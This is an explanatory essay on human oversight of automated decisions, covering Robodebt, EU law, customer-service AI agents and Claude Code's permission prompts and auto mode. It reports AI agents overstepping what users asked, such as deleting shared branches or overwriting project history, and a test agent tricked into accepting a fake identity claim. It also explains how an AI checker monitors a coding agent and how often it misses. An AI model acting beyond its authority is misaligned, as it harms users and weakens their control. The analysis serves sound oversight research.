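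At the same time, the burden of proof moved from officers to recipients, who now had to show that a debt did not exist, sometimes for work they had done five years earlier. The department's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months, and some employers had closed or were unhelpful. Staff deliberately left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters to make people respond online.

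The department sent its letter to the postal address or online account in its records, which for former recipients could be years out of date, so some people never saw it. In trials in 2015, about 60% of people did not respond, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). When people did not respond, the program averaged their income. Responding could also lead to averaging, because the letter asked people to confirm what an employer had reported. People who truthfully confirmed a yearly total were not warned that the program would then spread it over the whole year. By late January 2017, the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

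The department defended its accuracy by citing that about 80% of the letters it sent between July and December 2016 had led to a debt once the review was complete. Critics called the other 20% an error rate, which the department denied. Neither figure measures how many debts were correct, because the 80% included cases where somebody did not reply and the program found a debt by averaging their income, whether or not they owed anything. To find an error rate, the department would have had to obtain payslips for a sample of these cases and recalculate the debts.

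According to Justice Beach's 2026 judgment in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, the government unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about $751 million from 381,000 of them. For some of these people, a later calculation on proper evidence produced a debt as large as the amount the government had already taken. But the government had no legal basis for demanding money using only an average, and it could not tell which debts were real. The demands caused severe distress, and Beach refers to many documented deaths connected with them.

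The government announced in May 2020 that it would refund the money, and in June 2021 the court approved a further settlement of about $112 million. The Royal Commission then published thousands of documents that the victims' lawyers had not seen. These supported a claim that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or been recklessly indifferent to whether it was. A second settlement followed in September 2025, and Beach approved it in June 2026. The government will pay up to $548.5 million more, of which $475 million is for compensation and the rest for legal and administrative costs. People it recovered money from can take a fixed $1,750 without proving loss, or ask for an individual assessment. Beach expected the fixed payments to finish by February 2027 and the individual ones by the end of July 2028.

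The scheme also lost money. The budget had forecast savings of $4.77 billion, but the Royal Commission put the actual savings at $406 million and the costs of running and unwinding the scheme at $971 million, a net loss of $565 million. That calculation predates the second settlement.

### Reviewers and the rule they applied

CDOTrends' *The Robodebt Scandal* reports that the Royal Commission concluded that "removing the human element" was a key factor in the harm. Robodebt provides some evidence on whether putting a person back would have prevented that harm, because several kinds of people, with very different powers, reviewed its results.

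Staff ran the first version manually from July 2015, before the online system was ready, but still relied on averaged tax data when a recipient did not respond. The department's use of averaging rose sharply during this period, even though people were in the loop. The online version then removed most of the staff from the process. After heavy public criticism in early 2017, the minister required a manual step before the system could calculate a debt by averaging, but the department still used averaging in roughly 52% to 66% of its debt calculations between the financial years 2017–18 and 2019–20.

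A reviewer who applies the same rule to the same figures will get the same answer. In the student's case, the reviewer would check that $26,000 divided by 26 is $1,000, look up the benefit due on that income and approve a debt of $5,525. This reviewer can find a slip in the arithmetic or an employer counted twice, but will never catch the error in the rule, even with greater care or a lighter workload. To stop the wrong debt, the reviewer needs either the fortnightly payslips or the authority to refuse a debt without them. Compliance officers before Robodebt could get that evidence, so they would probably have cleared the student with one request to the employer.

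Some staff did see the problem, but noticing an error is of little use if the person who notices it can't stop the process. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, worried that the new process could not gather the information needed to investigate a discrepancy properly. She raised her concerns with her supervisor, a help desk and her directors, and in January 2017 with the head of the department, who did not engage with them.

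The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, was more independent but lacked information. In April 2017 the Ombudsman reported that the system's business rules accurately reflected the law, and ministers cited this report for two years as proof that the scheme was lawful. But the Department of Social Services had withheld its 2014 legal advice from the Ombudsman at first, then given a false explanation of why the advice no longer applied. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, and that another had intentionally misled colleagues while they prepared the 2015 proposal. It judged both to be serious corrupt conduct and cleared the other four people it investigated.

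Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which heard appeals against welfare decisions, checked the debts against the law and repeatedly cancelled debts because an average did not prove what anyone had earned. The tribunal said this clearly in a ruling of 8 March 2017, and the department did not appeal. It recalculated the debts of the people who had won but kept averaging everyone else's income. The tribunal did not publish decisions at this level, so other recipients could not easily learn of them. Few people were able to appeal, since the notices did not explain how the department had calculated the debt.

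In 2019 Madeleine Masterton and Deanna Amato challenged their debts in the Federal Court. The government avoided a ruling in Masterton's case by recalculating her debt as zero, but the case led it to seek advice from the Solicitor-General, who said in September that averaged data could not establish a debt without further evidence. In November the government conceded Amato's case. The court's order stated that there was "no probative material before the decision-maker" to support the assumption of equal earnings, as The Canberra Times' *Irrational government loses robodebt case in Federal Court* reported. According to court submissions published by Victoria Legal Aid, the government could have asked Amato's employer but had not. The cases led the government to stop raising debts by averaging alone that month, two years and eight months after the tribunal's ruling.

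People did catch the error, but only those who could compare a debt with something other than the rule, and only a court could make the department change the rule. The department could have found the error before launch. Its officers had already investigated about 20,000 files for each of the years in question, many with detailed pay records. Running the program on these files and comparing its debts with the officers' findings would have shown how often averaging gave the wrong debt. Lahiri tests specifications in a similar way, using outputs known to be correct. The officers had picked the files most likely to contain real overpayments, so the test would have made averaging look more accurate than it was, but it would still have exposed cases like the student's.

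### Articles 22 and 14

European law addresses automated decisions partly by requiring a person to be available or involved. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" (quoted in iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*). The right applies if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way, and it covers conventional programs as well as AI. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, that the person has explicitly consented to, or that EU or national law authorises with suitable safeguards. Under the first two exceptions, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision.

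Under guidance from European data protection regulators, an agency can't get around the word "solely" by paying somebody to click "approve" on each result. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider the relevant information. The EU's Court of Justice also took a broad view in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, holding that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score when deciding whether to deal with someone.

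If Article 22 had applied in Australia, the first online version of Robodebt would very likely have violated it, because in many cases no official made the decision and no statute authorised averaging. The version with a manual step is harder to judge. It would probably fail the regulators' test if the official only confirmed that a recipient had not replied, but it might pass if the official could obtain pay records and cancel the debt.

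Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which covers "high-risk" AI systems, is more specific about what an overseer must be able to do. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate for the system, the overseer must be able to understand its capacities and limitations, watch for malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system safely. The overseer must also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends. For some systems that identify people from a distance by their faces or other physical features, two people must separately confirm a match. Another article requires organisations that use high-risk AI to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

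The high-risk category covers two groups. The first is a list of uses in areas such as hiring, education, credit, policing and migration, and it includes AI that public authorities use to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim welfare benefits. The second is AI in products that already need safety checks under EU law, such as medical devices and lifts. The duties were originally due in August 2026 for the listed uses and August 2027 for the products. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Until December 2, 2027, Article 14 does not bind a welfare agency's supplier, although Article 22 of the GDPR still applies to the agency.

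Robodebt would probably fall outside Article 14 even after those dates. Reclaiming benefits is on the list, but the AI Act's introductory text excludes systems that only execute rules written entirely by people. The exclusion makes sense if the main worry is that AI behaves unpredictably. Robodebt was predictable, and an overseer who could stop it would still have needed a reason to do so. An overseer who understood the limits of averaging would have had to reject almost every debt that lacked further evidence, which amounts to rejecting the rule. The Act's separate duties on risk management and testing come closer to what Robodebt needed, because they concern the system as a whole.

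### Green's criticism and the case for keeping a person

The best-known criticism of such laws comes from Ben Green, a researcher on government algorithms at the University of Michigan. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green examined 41 policies from around the world and made two objections. First, people are mostly unable to do what the policies require. They often defer to an algorithm when it is wrong, and when they override it they frequently make the decision worse. Second, requiring oversight makes flawed systems seem acceptable. An agency can answer doubts about an algorithm by pointing to the person who supervises it, and blame for a bad result shifts from those who chose the algorithm to that person.

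The manual step added in 2017 closely fits Green's second objection, because it made the scheme easier to defend without changing the averaging or the burden of proof. The Royal Commission accepted that the minister partly wanted to make the system work better, but it also found that the changes served to repair the scheme's public image and avoid scrutiny of its fundamental features.

The same argument has come up since. iTnews reported that Bill Shorten, then the minister responsible for Australia's disability insurance scheme, rejected comparisons between the scheme's automated assessments and Robodebt. He said the assessments kept a human in the loop and staff could modify people's plans. That power is a real difference if staff use it. But according to an opinion piece in The New Daily (2026), reviewers of a current government assessment system can only order a new assessment, and the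 system then decides again. If that is correct, an appeal leads back to the same rule, and the reviewer has less power than the tribunal members who cancelled Robodebt debts.

Supporters of human oversight can reply that it has purposes besides accuracy. Someone facing a demand for money needs a person who will hear their explanation of what happened, can consider facts the system did not collect, and must give reasons. It also matters that an identifiable official is legally responsible. Robodebt supports this reply too. Amato's case succeeded because the law required a decision-maker to be satisfied that a debt existed, and an average was not a sufficient basis for that. If the law had made the program's output binding, the court would have had much less to examine. *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (Murray, Cheong and Paterson, 2023) likewise identifies a culture of ethics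 and systems of accountability within institutions as the best protection.

Appeals still protect only the people who use them. The Royal Commission concluded that individual review "could make no impression" on a failure of this size, according to the Attorney-General's Department's summary. If each successful appeal corrects one debt while the agency sends thousands of new letters every week, the number of wrong debts keeps growing. An appeal is much more useful if the result obliges the agency to look for other cases with the same error.

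*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, supports Green's first objection. About 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI system. They were as likely to follow a system that discriminated as one designed to be fair, and their oversight did not prevent discrimination. In later interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of fairness and wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI. The experiment used made-up cases and gave applicants no chance to object, so it provides little evidence about the value of an appeal. But it is direct evidence that overseers can't be relied on to notice a bad rule by reviewing one case at a time. A bias may be visible only across hundreds of decisions that each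 look reasonable. Whether people improve AI decisions also depends on the task, and the evidence from medicine is more mixed.

Green would still allow human oversight, but before adopting an algorithm, agencies would have to justify using it and produce evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public would then be able to review and approve that justification. In Robodebt's case, the department would have had to explain why a yearly total was evidence of fortnightly income. The 2014 legal advice shows that the government could not explain this, and a requirement to publish an explanation would have made the advice much harder to hide.

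The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made similar recommendations. It asked the government to consider a legal framework under which agencies would explain automated decisions in plain language, provide a clear path to review and make their business rules available to independent experts. It also suggested a body to audit automated decisions for fairness and technical soundness. Published rules would have helped here, because anyone who knew the law could have spotted the error from the instruction to divide by 26, without seeing anyone's file. The government accepted these recommendations at least in principle in November 2023, but neither the framework nor the auditing body existed by April 2026, according to The New Daily's piece.

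Terry Carney, a legal scholar and former tribunal member who had ruled against Robodebt debts, doubts that such measures go far enough. His *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* argues that the reforms protect individual rights better but do little about the structural reasons governments build such systems. An auditor can compare a rule with the law, but a government that badly wants the savings may still ignore the auditor, as the Australian government ignored its lawyers and its tribunal.

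## Customer service: fixed steps or steps chosen by the model

Unlike Robodebt's program, which could not take in a recipient's explanation, a language model in charge of customer service can follow almost any explanation a customer offers, and it may accept one it should refuse.

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a set of tests for AI customer service agents, includes a typical request from a shopper called Mei Davis. She wants to return a water bottle that cost $54.04 and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can't do both, she wants to hear how much each option would save her and then take the better one. The shop allows only one return or exchange per delivered order, and the exchange would save her only $41.64, so the correct result is a refund of $54.04 to her credit card.

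### One refund in two designs

Suppose the shop gives this request to an agent. The agent receives the refund policy as text, along with tools for finding customers, reading orders, and making returns and exchanges. It asks Davis who she is, looks up her order, works out both amounts, asks her to confirm, and makes the return. The model chooses each of these steps, so it can leave one out or take them in the wrong order. In a similar τ-bench conversation, GPT-4o exchanged one of two items straight away, which used up the only exchange allowed on the order, so the customer couldn't exchange the other item.

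In a workflow, a program controls the most important steps. It sends Davis a one-time code and compares it with what she types. It then loads the order, confirms that the order has arrived and that she has not already used her one return, and compares the refund with a limit of, say, $100. A refund above the limit goes to an employee. The model can call the refund tool only after these checks pass. It still reads her messages, works out what she wants, explains the options and gets her answer.

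If the code is correct, this workflow will never pay somebody who fails the identity check. But it may handle Davis's request worse than the agent would. If the programmer wrote one branch for returns and another for exchanges, neither branch compares the two options, and Davis may have to do that herself. The agent can compare them without a special branch, since it can read about both in the policy and calculate the amounts.

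### Why Salesforce redesigned Agentforce

Salesforce, which sells software for managing customers, moved its Agentforce product from something like the agent to something like the workflow. The new version has been generally available since February 2026. Salesforce's explanation is a vendor's description of its own product, and it gives reasons for the change but no error rates from before and after.

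*Building Enterprise AI Agents That Are Both Autonomous and Reliable*, by Salesforce's Phil Mui, begins with a test from early 2025 in which an engineer tried to mislead an early refund agent by typing "my very valid and very verified email." The agent accepted this as proof of identity and prepared the refund. Mui thinks this happened because language models look for a plausible reading of what people write. Developers can respond to such failures by adding instructions to the prompt, a cycle that Salesforce's engineers call "doom-prompting", but the model may still not follow them. Fixed decision trees, by contrast, fail when a customer phrases something in a way nobody anticipated.

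In the old version of Agentforce, the model chose every action in response to the customer's latest message, according to Salesforce's guidance for software architects. The same request could take different routes, and the agent could lose track of what a customer had already done and ask for it again. Even a simple conversation needed at least three calls to the model. In the new version, developers write a script that mixes ordinary code with instructions for the model.

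Salesforce gives a bank transfer as an example. A variable called `validation_passed` starts as false. Code checks that the customer has given both accounts and a positive amount, that the amount is within the transfer limit and that the balance covers it. Until all of these checks succeed, the transfer tool is missing from the model's list of tools, so a customer can't persuade the model to make the transfer anyway. If the amount is over the limit, the model offers alternatives, including splitting it into several transfers. The code therefore limits each transfer but not necessarily the total. If the bank wanted to cap how much a thief could take from an account, this rule would be too loose, even if the code enforced it strictly.

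Mui suggests asking how much "subjectiveness" each step can tolerate. Deciding whether a customer has proved their identity should involve none, but a polite request for an order number can be worded in many ways.

Workflows have faults of their own, and a developer who doesn't know about them may not get the guarantee they expected. Salesforce warns that code at the start of a stage runs again after every tool call, so a developer who puts a refund there might pay it twice. If an action shows its result directly to the customer, the system skips the code that should run afterwards, including any checks in it. And if the condition for using a tool is still true after the model has used it, the model may call the tool repeatedly.

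A rule can also forbid too much. Salesforce's *The "Intern" in the Machine* describes how the company's service agent began recommending competitors' software to customers. Salesforce told it never to mention another company's product, which made it useless to customers who wanted to connect Salesforce to software they already owned. The company then replaced the rule with an instruction to act in the customer's best interest "while maintaining your identity as a Salesforce employee." This let the model decide again when to mention other products, during the same period that the company was moving identity checks into code.

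### Errors over many steps

Long conversations are harder because each step can introduce an error. If a task has *n* steps, each step succeeds with probability *p*, and errors are independent, the whole task succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ. With twenty steps at 99% each, that is 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82, so nearly one customer in five gets a wrong result. If a check after each step catches and corrects 90% of the errors and never spoils a correct step, the error rate per step falls from 1% to 0.1%, and the task succeeds with probability 0.999²⁰ ≈ 0.98.

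Errors tend to bunch together in the same conversations, because an agent that opens the wrong order will probably get the price, the delivery date and the refund wrong too. If each of 20 steps has a 1% error rate, the success rate is lowest when no conversation has more than one error, so that 20 × 1% = 20% of conversations fail. It is highest when all the errors fall in the same 1% of conversations. The success rate must therefore lie between 80% and 99%, and assuming independent errors gives a figure near the bottom of that range. The formula also doesn't account for agents sometimes noticing and repairing their mistakes.

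Dependence does more damage when the check makes the same mistakes as the agent. Suppose half of the errors come from misreading the refund policy, and the check is a second model that misreads it in the same way. If the check catches 90% of the other half, it catches 45% of all errors, and the success rate is only about 90%. A 45% catch rate is plausible, since the weakest of the AI reviewers that Zhong and colleagues tested on larger coding tasks did no better. A line of code that compares the delivery date with today's date doesn't depend on the agent's reading of the policy, although the person who wrote it may have misread it too.

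### pass^k and the τ-bench tests

Averages hide how often an agent will handle the same request correctly for one customer after another. Yao and colleagues therefore introduced a measure called pass^k, the chance that all *k* attempts at the same task succeed. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time on every task has a pass^8 of 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43, so if eight customers bring it the same problem, at least one of them will probably get a wrong result. To estimate pass^k, researchers run each task *n* times, count the successes *c*, calculate

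C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*, and average this over the tasks. For example, six successes in eight runs give a pass^2 of 15/28, or about 0.54.

Programmers often use a different measure, pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. It suits a search for proofs in Lean, where failed attempts do little harm. It suits customer service less well, because a shop that has refunded the wrong person can't discard the attempt and try again.

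In τ-bench, a language model plays the customer from written instructions, and the agent talks to this simulated customer while it reads and changes a database. A program then checks that the database matches the one correct final state and that the agent gave the customer any figures they asked for, so the conversation itself can vary. The researchers ran each retail task more than 40 times and revised unclear instructions to make sure the task had only one acceptable outcome. The check is still slightly too loose, because an agent that makes the right refund without asking the customer to confirm it breaks the shop's policy but passes the test.

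In the 2024 results, which are now dated, GPT-4o succeeded in about 61% of attempts at the retail tasks and 35% at the airline tasks, and its pass^8 on the retail tasks was below 25%. When Yao and colleagues removed the policy from GPT-4o's instructions, its retail score fell only from 61.2% to 56.8%, so most of its successes seem to have come from common sense rather than from following the shop's rules. On the airline tasks, where the rules on baggage and cancellations are more arbitrary, its score fell from 33.2% to 10.8%.

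Like the coding benchmarks that OpenAI audited, τ-bench contained mistakes. Researchers later found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks. According to Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page, some of the official answers required the agent to cancel flights that the policy did not allow it to cancel. An agent that followed the policy would have failed those tasks.

### Harder successors

Sierra, the company behind τ-bench, says that leading models now routinely exceed 80% on its older tests. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) introduced a harder test, set in a bank. The agent has to find the relevant policies among 698 documents, which also contain the only descriptions of some of its tools. The 97 tasks need an average of 9.5 tool calls each. The best result in March 2026 was 25.5%, from GPT-5.2. Even when the researchers gave the models exactly the documents they needed, the best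 score was 39.7%, from Claude Opus 4.5.

Scores have risen quickly since then. Sierra's *τ-knowledge* (2026) reports 37.4% for GPT-5.5, with a pass^4 of 20.6%. If GPT-5.5 had the same chance on every task, its pass^4 would be 0.374⁴, or about 2%. The real figure is about ten times that because the model handles some tasks dependably and almost always fails others. A bank that can tell the two groups apart can give its staff the tasks the model usually fails. By the start of December 2026, Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* listed Qwen3.8 Max first with 51.3%, followed by Grok 4.6 with 50.7% and Muse Spark 1.3 with 50.5%.

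Shi and colleagues also grouped the failures by cause, which suggests how much fixed steps could help. In about 5% of failures, the agent did things in the wrong order. For example, the bank automatically rejects a request for a higher credit limit while a dispute is pending, but many agents handled the two in whatever order the customer mentioned them. In about 4%, the agent accepted a customer's claim without checking it, such as a claim that the bank had approved all their disputes when the system showed one still under review. Code could prevent most of these errors. It would help much less with the 23% that came from inefficient searches and unjustified assumptions, or the 14.5% that came from complicated interactions between products, such as whether a bonus for taking a credit card outweighs a lower basic interest rate. On this evidence, fixed steps are better at preventing particular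 expensive errors than at raising the overall success rate.

In September 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced the banking test in its overall index with AutomationBench-AA, a set of 657 business tasks that includes customer support. An agent earns partial credit for each objective it completes, but scores zero on a task if it breaks any of that task's rules. GPT-6 Astra had the highest score, 68.5%, but it completed every objective without breaking a rule in only 41.6% of tasks. Claude Fable 5.1 did so in 32.1%.

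Customers who call may get worse service than those who type. *τ-Voice* (2026), a spoken version of τ-bench, found that voice agents completed 31–51% of tasks even with clear audio, compared with 85% for GPT-5 in text.

### Whether consistency has kept pace with accuracy

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), all at Princeton University, set out to measure reliability separately from accuracy. They borrowed four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power and turned them into twelve measures.

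| Dimension | Question | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent behave the same way each time? | Success, types of action, order of actions, and cost over repeated runs |
| Robustness | Does it cope when conditions change? | Success after tool failures, changed data formats and reworded requests |
| Predictability | Does its confidence match its results? | Whether stated confidence is accurate on average, whether it is higher for successes than for failures, and a score that combines both |
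| Safety | How much harm do its failures do? | Share of tasks without a rule violation, and the severity of violations |

They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on the 26 airline tasks without known errors and on 165 general assistant tasks from a benchmark called GAIA. Each model attempted every task five times. If it succeeded in a share *p* of its attempts at a task, its outcome consistency for that task was

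(2*p* − 1)².

An agent that succeeds or fails on all five attempts at a task gets a consistency score of 1. Four successes give 0.36, and three give 0.04. Two agents can therefore have the same accuracy but very different consistency. An agent that solves 80% of tasks every time and never solves the rest scores 1, while one that solves every task four times out of five scores 0.36. A shop could train staff to take over the tasks the first agent always fails, but it couldn't predict when the second would fail.

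Consistency has improved less than accuracy. Across models released over 24 months, overall reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks and hardly at all on GAIA. Outcome consistency was low for all models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more from run to run because they can solve a problem in more ways. Most models handled broken tools well, but many did worse when a request was reworded.

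Other measures improved more. Recent models state their confidence more accurately, and the newest ones break far fewer rules. Wrong charges and refunds were still the most common violation.

Part of the lag in consistency follows from the formula. An agent that fails every time scores 1, and its score drops to 0 as it improves to a 50% success rate. Low consistency therefore partly reflects tasks at the edge of what a model can do, and consistency should rise as the model masters them. Rabanser and colleagues also connected the models to each benchmark in only one way and relied on an AI judge to identify rule violations. But their practical advice doesn't depend on these details. They argue that the more an agent does without a person's approval, the more reliable it needs to be. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time but fails unpredictably could be a good assistant to an employee and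 still be unfit to issue refunds alone.

### Writing a rule once or judging each case

Even a dependable rule may not be worth writing. Let *F* be the cost of writing and testing it, *J* the average cost of judging a case individually, and *R* the average cost of applying the rule. Both averages include the losses from wrong decisions, which the token formula of Trooskens and colleagues left out. The rule has paid for itself after

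*N*\* = *F* / (*J* − *R*) cases.

Suppose a rule for refunds costs $7,000 to write and test. A model costs 10 cents per request and decides wrongly 2% of the time. Each wrong decision loses $40 on average, so *J* = 0.10 + 0.02 × 40 = $0.90. The rule costs almost nothing to run and is wrong 0.5% of the time, so *R* = $0.20. The break-even point is then 7,000 / 0.70 = 10,000 refunds. A large shop might process that many in a week, but a small one might never reach that number.

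If the rule is wrong 3% of the time, perhaps because it refuses many customers who have good reasons for a late return, *R* is $1.20. Each use of the rule then costs more than judgment, so the rule will not pay for itself however many refunds it handles. Robodebt's planners made roughly this mistake when they counted the savings from not investigating each case but left out the cost of wrong debts.

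Legal scholars have compared the same costs for much longer. A rule, such as a speed limit of 100 kilometres an hour, settles in advance what is allowed, while a standard, such as "drive at a reasonable speed", leaves a court to settle it afterwards. Louis Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, argued that rules usually cost more to create, whereas standards cost more for people to interpret and for courts to apply. Rules are therefore the better choice for situations that come up often. Kaplow also pointed out that people are more likely to comply with the law when they can cheaply find out what it requires. A refund rule has a similar advantage, because customers who know they have 30 days to return an item can plan around it.

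Kaplow treated the choice between rules and standards as separate from the choice between simple and detailed laws. Salesforce's ban on naming other companies, for example, failed because it was too simple. A longer rule that let the agent discuss software the customer already owned might have worked, but it would have cost more to write and test, so *F* would have been higher.

AI makes judging a case much cheaper than a court hearing or a conversation with an employee, and it also makes rules cheaper to write as code. Casey and Niblett (2015), in *The Death of Rules and Standards*, predicted that technology would make the choice between rules and standards unnecessary. Lawmakers would state a complex goal, and machines would turn it into a "micro-directive", a specific instruction for the situation at hand, which would combine the flexibility of a standard with the clarity of a rule. A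 shop's agent could likewise tell each customer in advance exactly what they are entitled to. This only works if the agent gives the same answer when the customer asks again the next day, and the Princeton study found little progress on consistency.

### The case against fixed steps

Many people who build AI systems think that companies write far too many fixed steps. They draw on computer scientist Rich Sutton's "bitter lesson" that general methods with more computing power have repeatedly beaten methods that rely on human expertise about the task. Martin (2025) applies this lesson to AI products and quotes Hyung Won Chung of OpenAI, who advises adding the structure that current models need and removing it later, because it "will bottleneck further improvement." Martin learned this while building a research assistant. Models in 2023 used tools unreliably and could take in little text at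 once, so fixing their steps made sense. As models improved, the fixed steps limited what they could do.

The consulting firm Forrester makes a similar point about business software in *The Flowchart Is Dead*. It argues that when models were weak, it was sensible to give up autonomy for predictability by using flowcharts with a few AI components, but that newer models are beginning to do the work of this scaffolding. leehanchung (2026) goes further in *Hidden Technical Debt of AI Systems*, predicting that almost all such code will "dissolve into the next generation of models" and that teams who treat it as permanent will spend a year removing it.

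The break-even formula shows why this could be expensive. Suppose the refund rule needs $2,000 of repairs a year as products and policies change. The rule saves 70 cents per refund, so it takes about 2,900 refunds a year to cover the repairs. If a better model then reduces wrong decisions from 2% to 0.8%, *J* falls to $0.42 and the rule saves only 22 cents per refund. The break-even point rises from 10,000 refunds to about 32,000, and it now takes about 9,100 refunds a year to cover the repairs. A company that wrote hundreds of such rules for an old model might well be better off deleting most of them.

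The best score on the banking test doubled within nine months without anyone having to write a workflow for those tasks, which supports this view. Salesforce partly agrees. It compares its agents to interns, who start with a script and get more freedom as they prove themselves, and it admits that too rigid a boundary between code and model makes an agent expensive to maintain.

Econlib's *Learning the Bitter Lesson in 2026* (2026) replies that bigger models do work better but remain unpredictable, so businesses will still need human oversight and tests for their own field. It draws on the economist Joshua Gans, who argues that users run into errors where they most need help. Raykar (2025), taking a position in between, would leave the method to the agent where the goal is clear and somebody can verify the result, as in coding or search, but would keep ordinary code for jobs that better training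 won't take care of, such as retrying a failed operation, and for simple tasks such as sorting records into categories.

The critics are most convincing about steps that were added to make up for a model's weakness. If a workflow splits a customer's message into separate requests because an old model kept forgetting the last one, a better model may not need the help. But leehanchung also expects code that lists the tools an agent may use to disappear, and some of those restrictions have nothing to do with the model's ability. The shop requires proof of identity because it doesn't want to pay strangers, and it would require that proof even if a very capable employee handled the request. A later section describes how companies enforce such limits on agents.

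When a new model comes out, the shop can remove one step at a time in a test copy of its system and see whether pass^k falls. This helps find steps the model no longer needs, but it doesn't justify removing the $100 limit. Even if the model makes no mistakes in 300 independent test conversations, its true error rate could be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. In a shop that pays 100,000 refunds a year, that could mean 1,000 wrong refunds, and the limit caps the cost of each one.

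## Coding agents: a person approving each action

A shop can cap what its refund agent pays out, but programmers often give a coding agent much wider powers. Anthropic's Claude Code can edit files on the programmer's own computer and run the same commands that the programmer would type, which might run tests or delete a database. Until August 2026, Claude Code's standard protection against a bad command was to ask the user before running it.

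### Permission prompts and auto mode

Claude Code showed the user each command or file change it proposed and waited for approval before acting. This keeps a person fully in the loop, but a long task can produce hundreds of prompts. One practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something." Of the 107 practitioners who answered the paper's survey questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 20.6% said they approved by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. Anthropic calls this approval fatigue.

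Many users avoid some or all of the prompts. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), by June 2026 about half of active command-line users had written rules that approved some commands in advance. Many of these rules allowed any Python program to run, which in practice allows almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips the prompts entirely.

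Reading an approval prompt doesn't always help either. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about AI agents and users' files, and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt gave the user too little information. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains.

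In March 2026 Anthropic introduced auto mode, in which a second AI model reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. Since August 14 it has been the default for new sessions on several subscription plans. In this mode, the agent carries out most actions directly, with an automatic reviewer. The reviewer is probabilistic, unlike the refund checks that a programmer writes as code.

In the system described in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Claude Code first allows actions that change nothing, such as reading a file, and file edits inside the project, which the user can inspect and undo later. Most other actions go to the checking model, which gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If the answer is no, the model checks the action again, this time reasoning it through. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, the quick check alone blocked 8.5% of harmless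 actions, and adding the second check reduced this to 0.4%.

The checking model decides whether the user authorised each action. It sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to persuade it to approve a bad action. In one case from Anthropic's records, a user asked Claude to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a project). Claude began deleting branches from the shared copy, although the user may have meant only the ones on their own machine. Auto mode's rules block this because the request was vague and the deletion irreversible. After a block, Claude looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user about each action.

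At its launch, the check missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, it might treat "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. Some of the 52 actions were included because an employee had refused them, so the test could not show whether the check was better than a person.

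### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic then compared the two directly. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers for what they thought was a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage. Anthropic also ran auto mode on the same commands.

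The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, a catch rate of 13.6%. The automatic check stopped 937, or 89.0%. Anthropic also reported that the check blocked 800 commands that a person had approved, while people blocked only six that the check had allowed.

| | Person stopped it | Person approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check stopped it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Check allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
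| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If a firm had used both and let either one stop a command, they would have stopped 943, or 89.6%. That is only 0.6 percentage points more than the check alone, but 76 points more than the person alone.

The testers also did worse on the commands that the check missed, stopping only 5.2% of them, compared with 14.6% of those it blocked. If the testers' mistakes had been independent of the check's, they would have stopped about 16 of the 116 commands it missed, instead of six. Some dangerous commands probably resemble harmless ones closely enough that both the testers and the check missed them.

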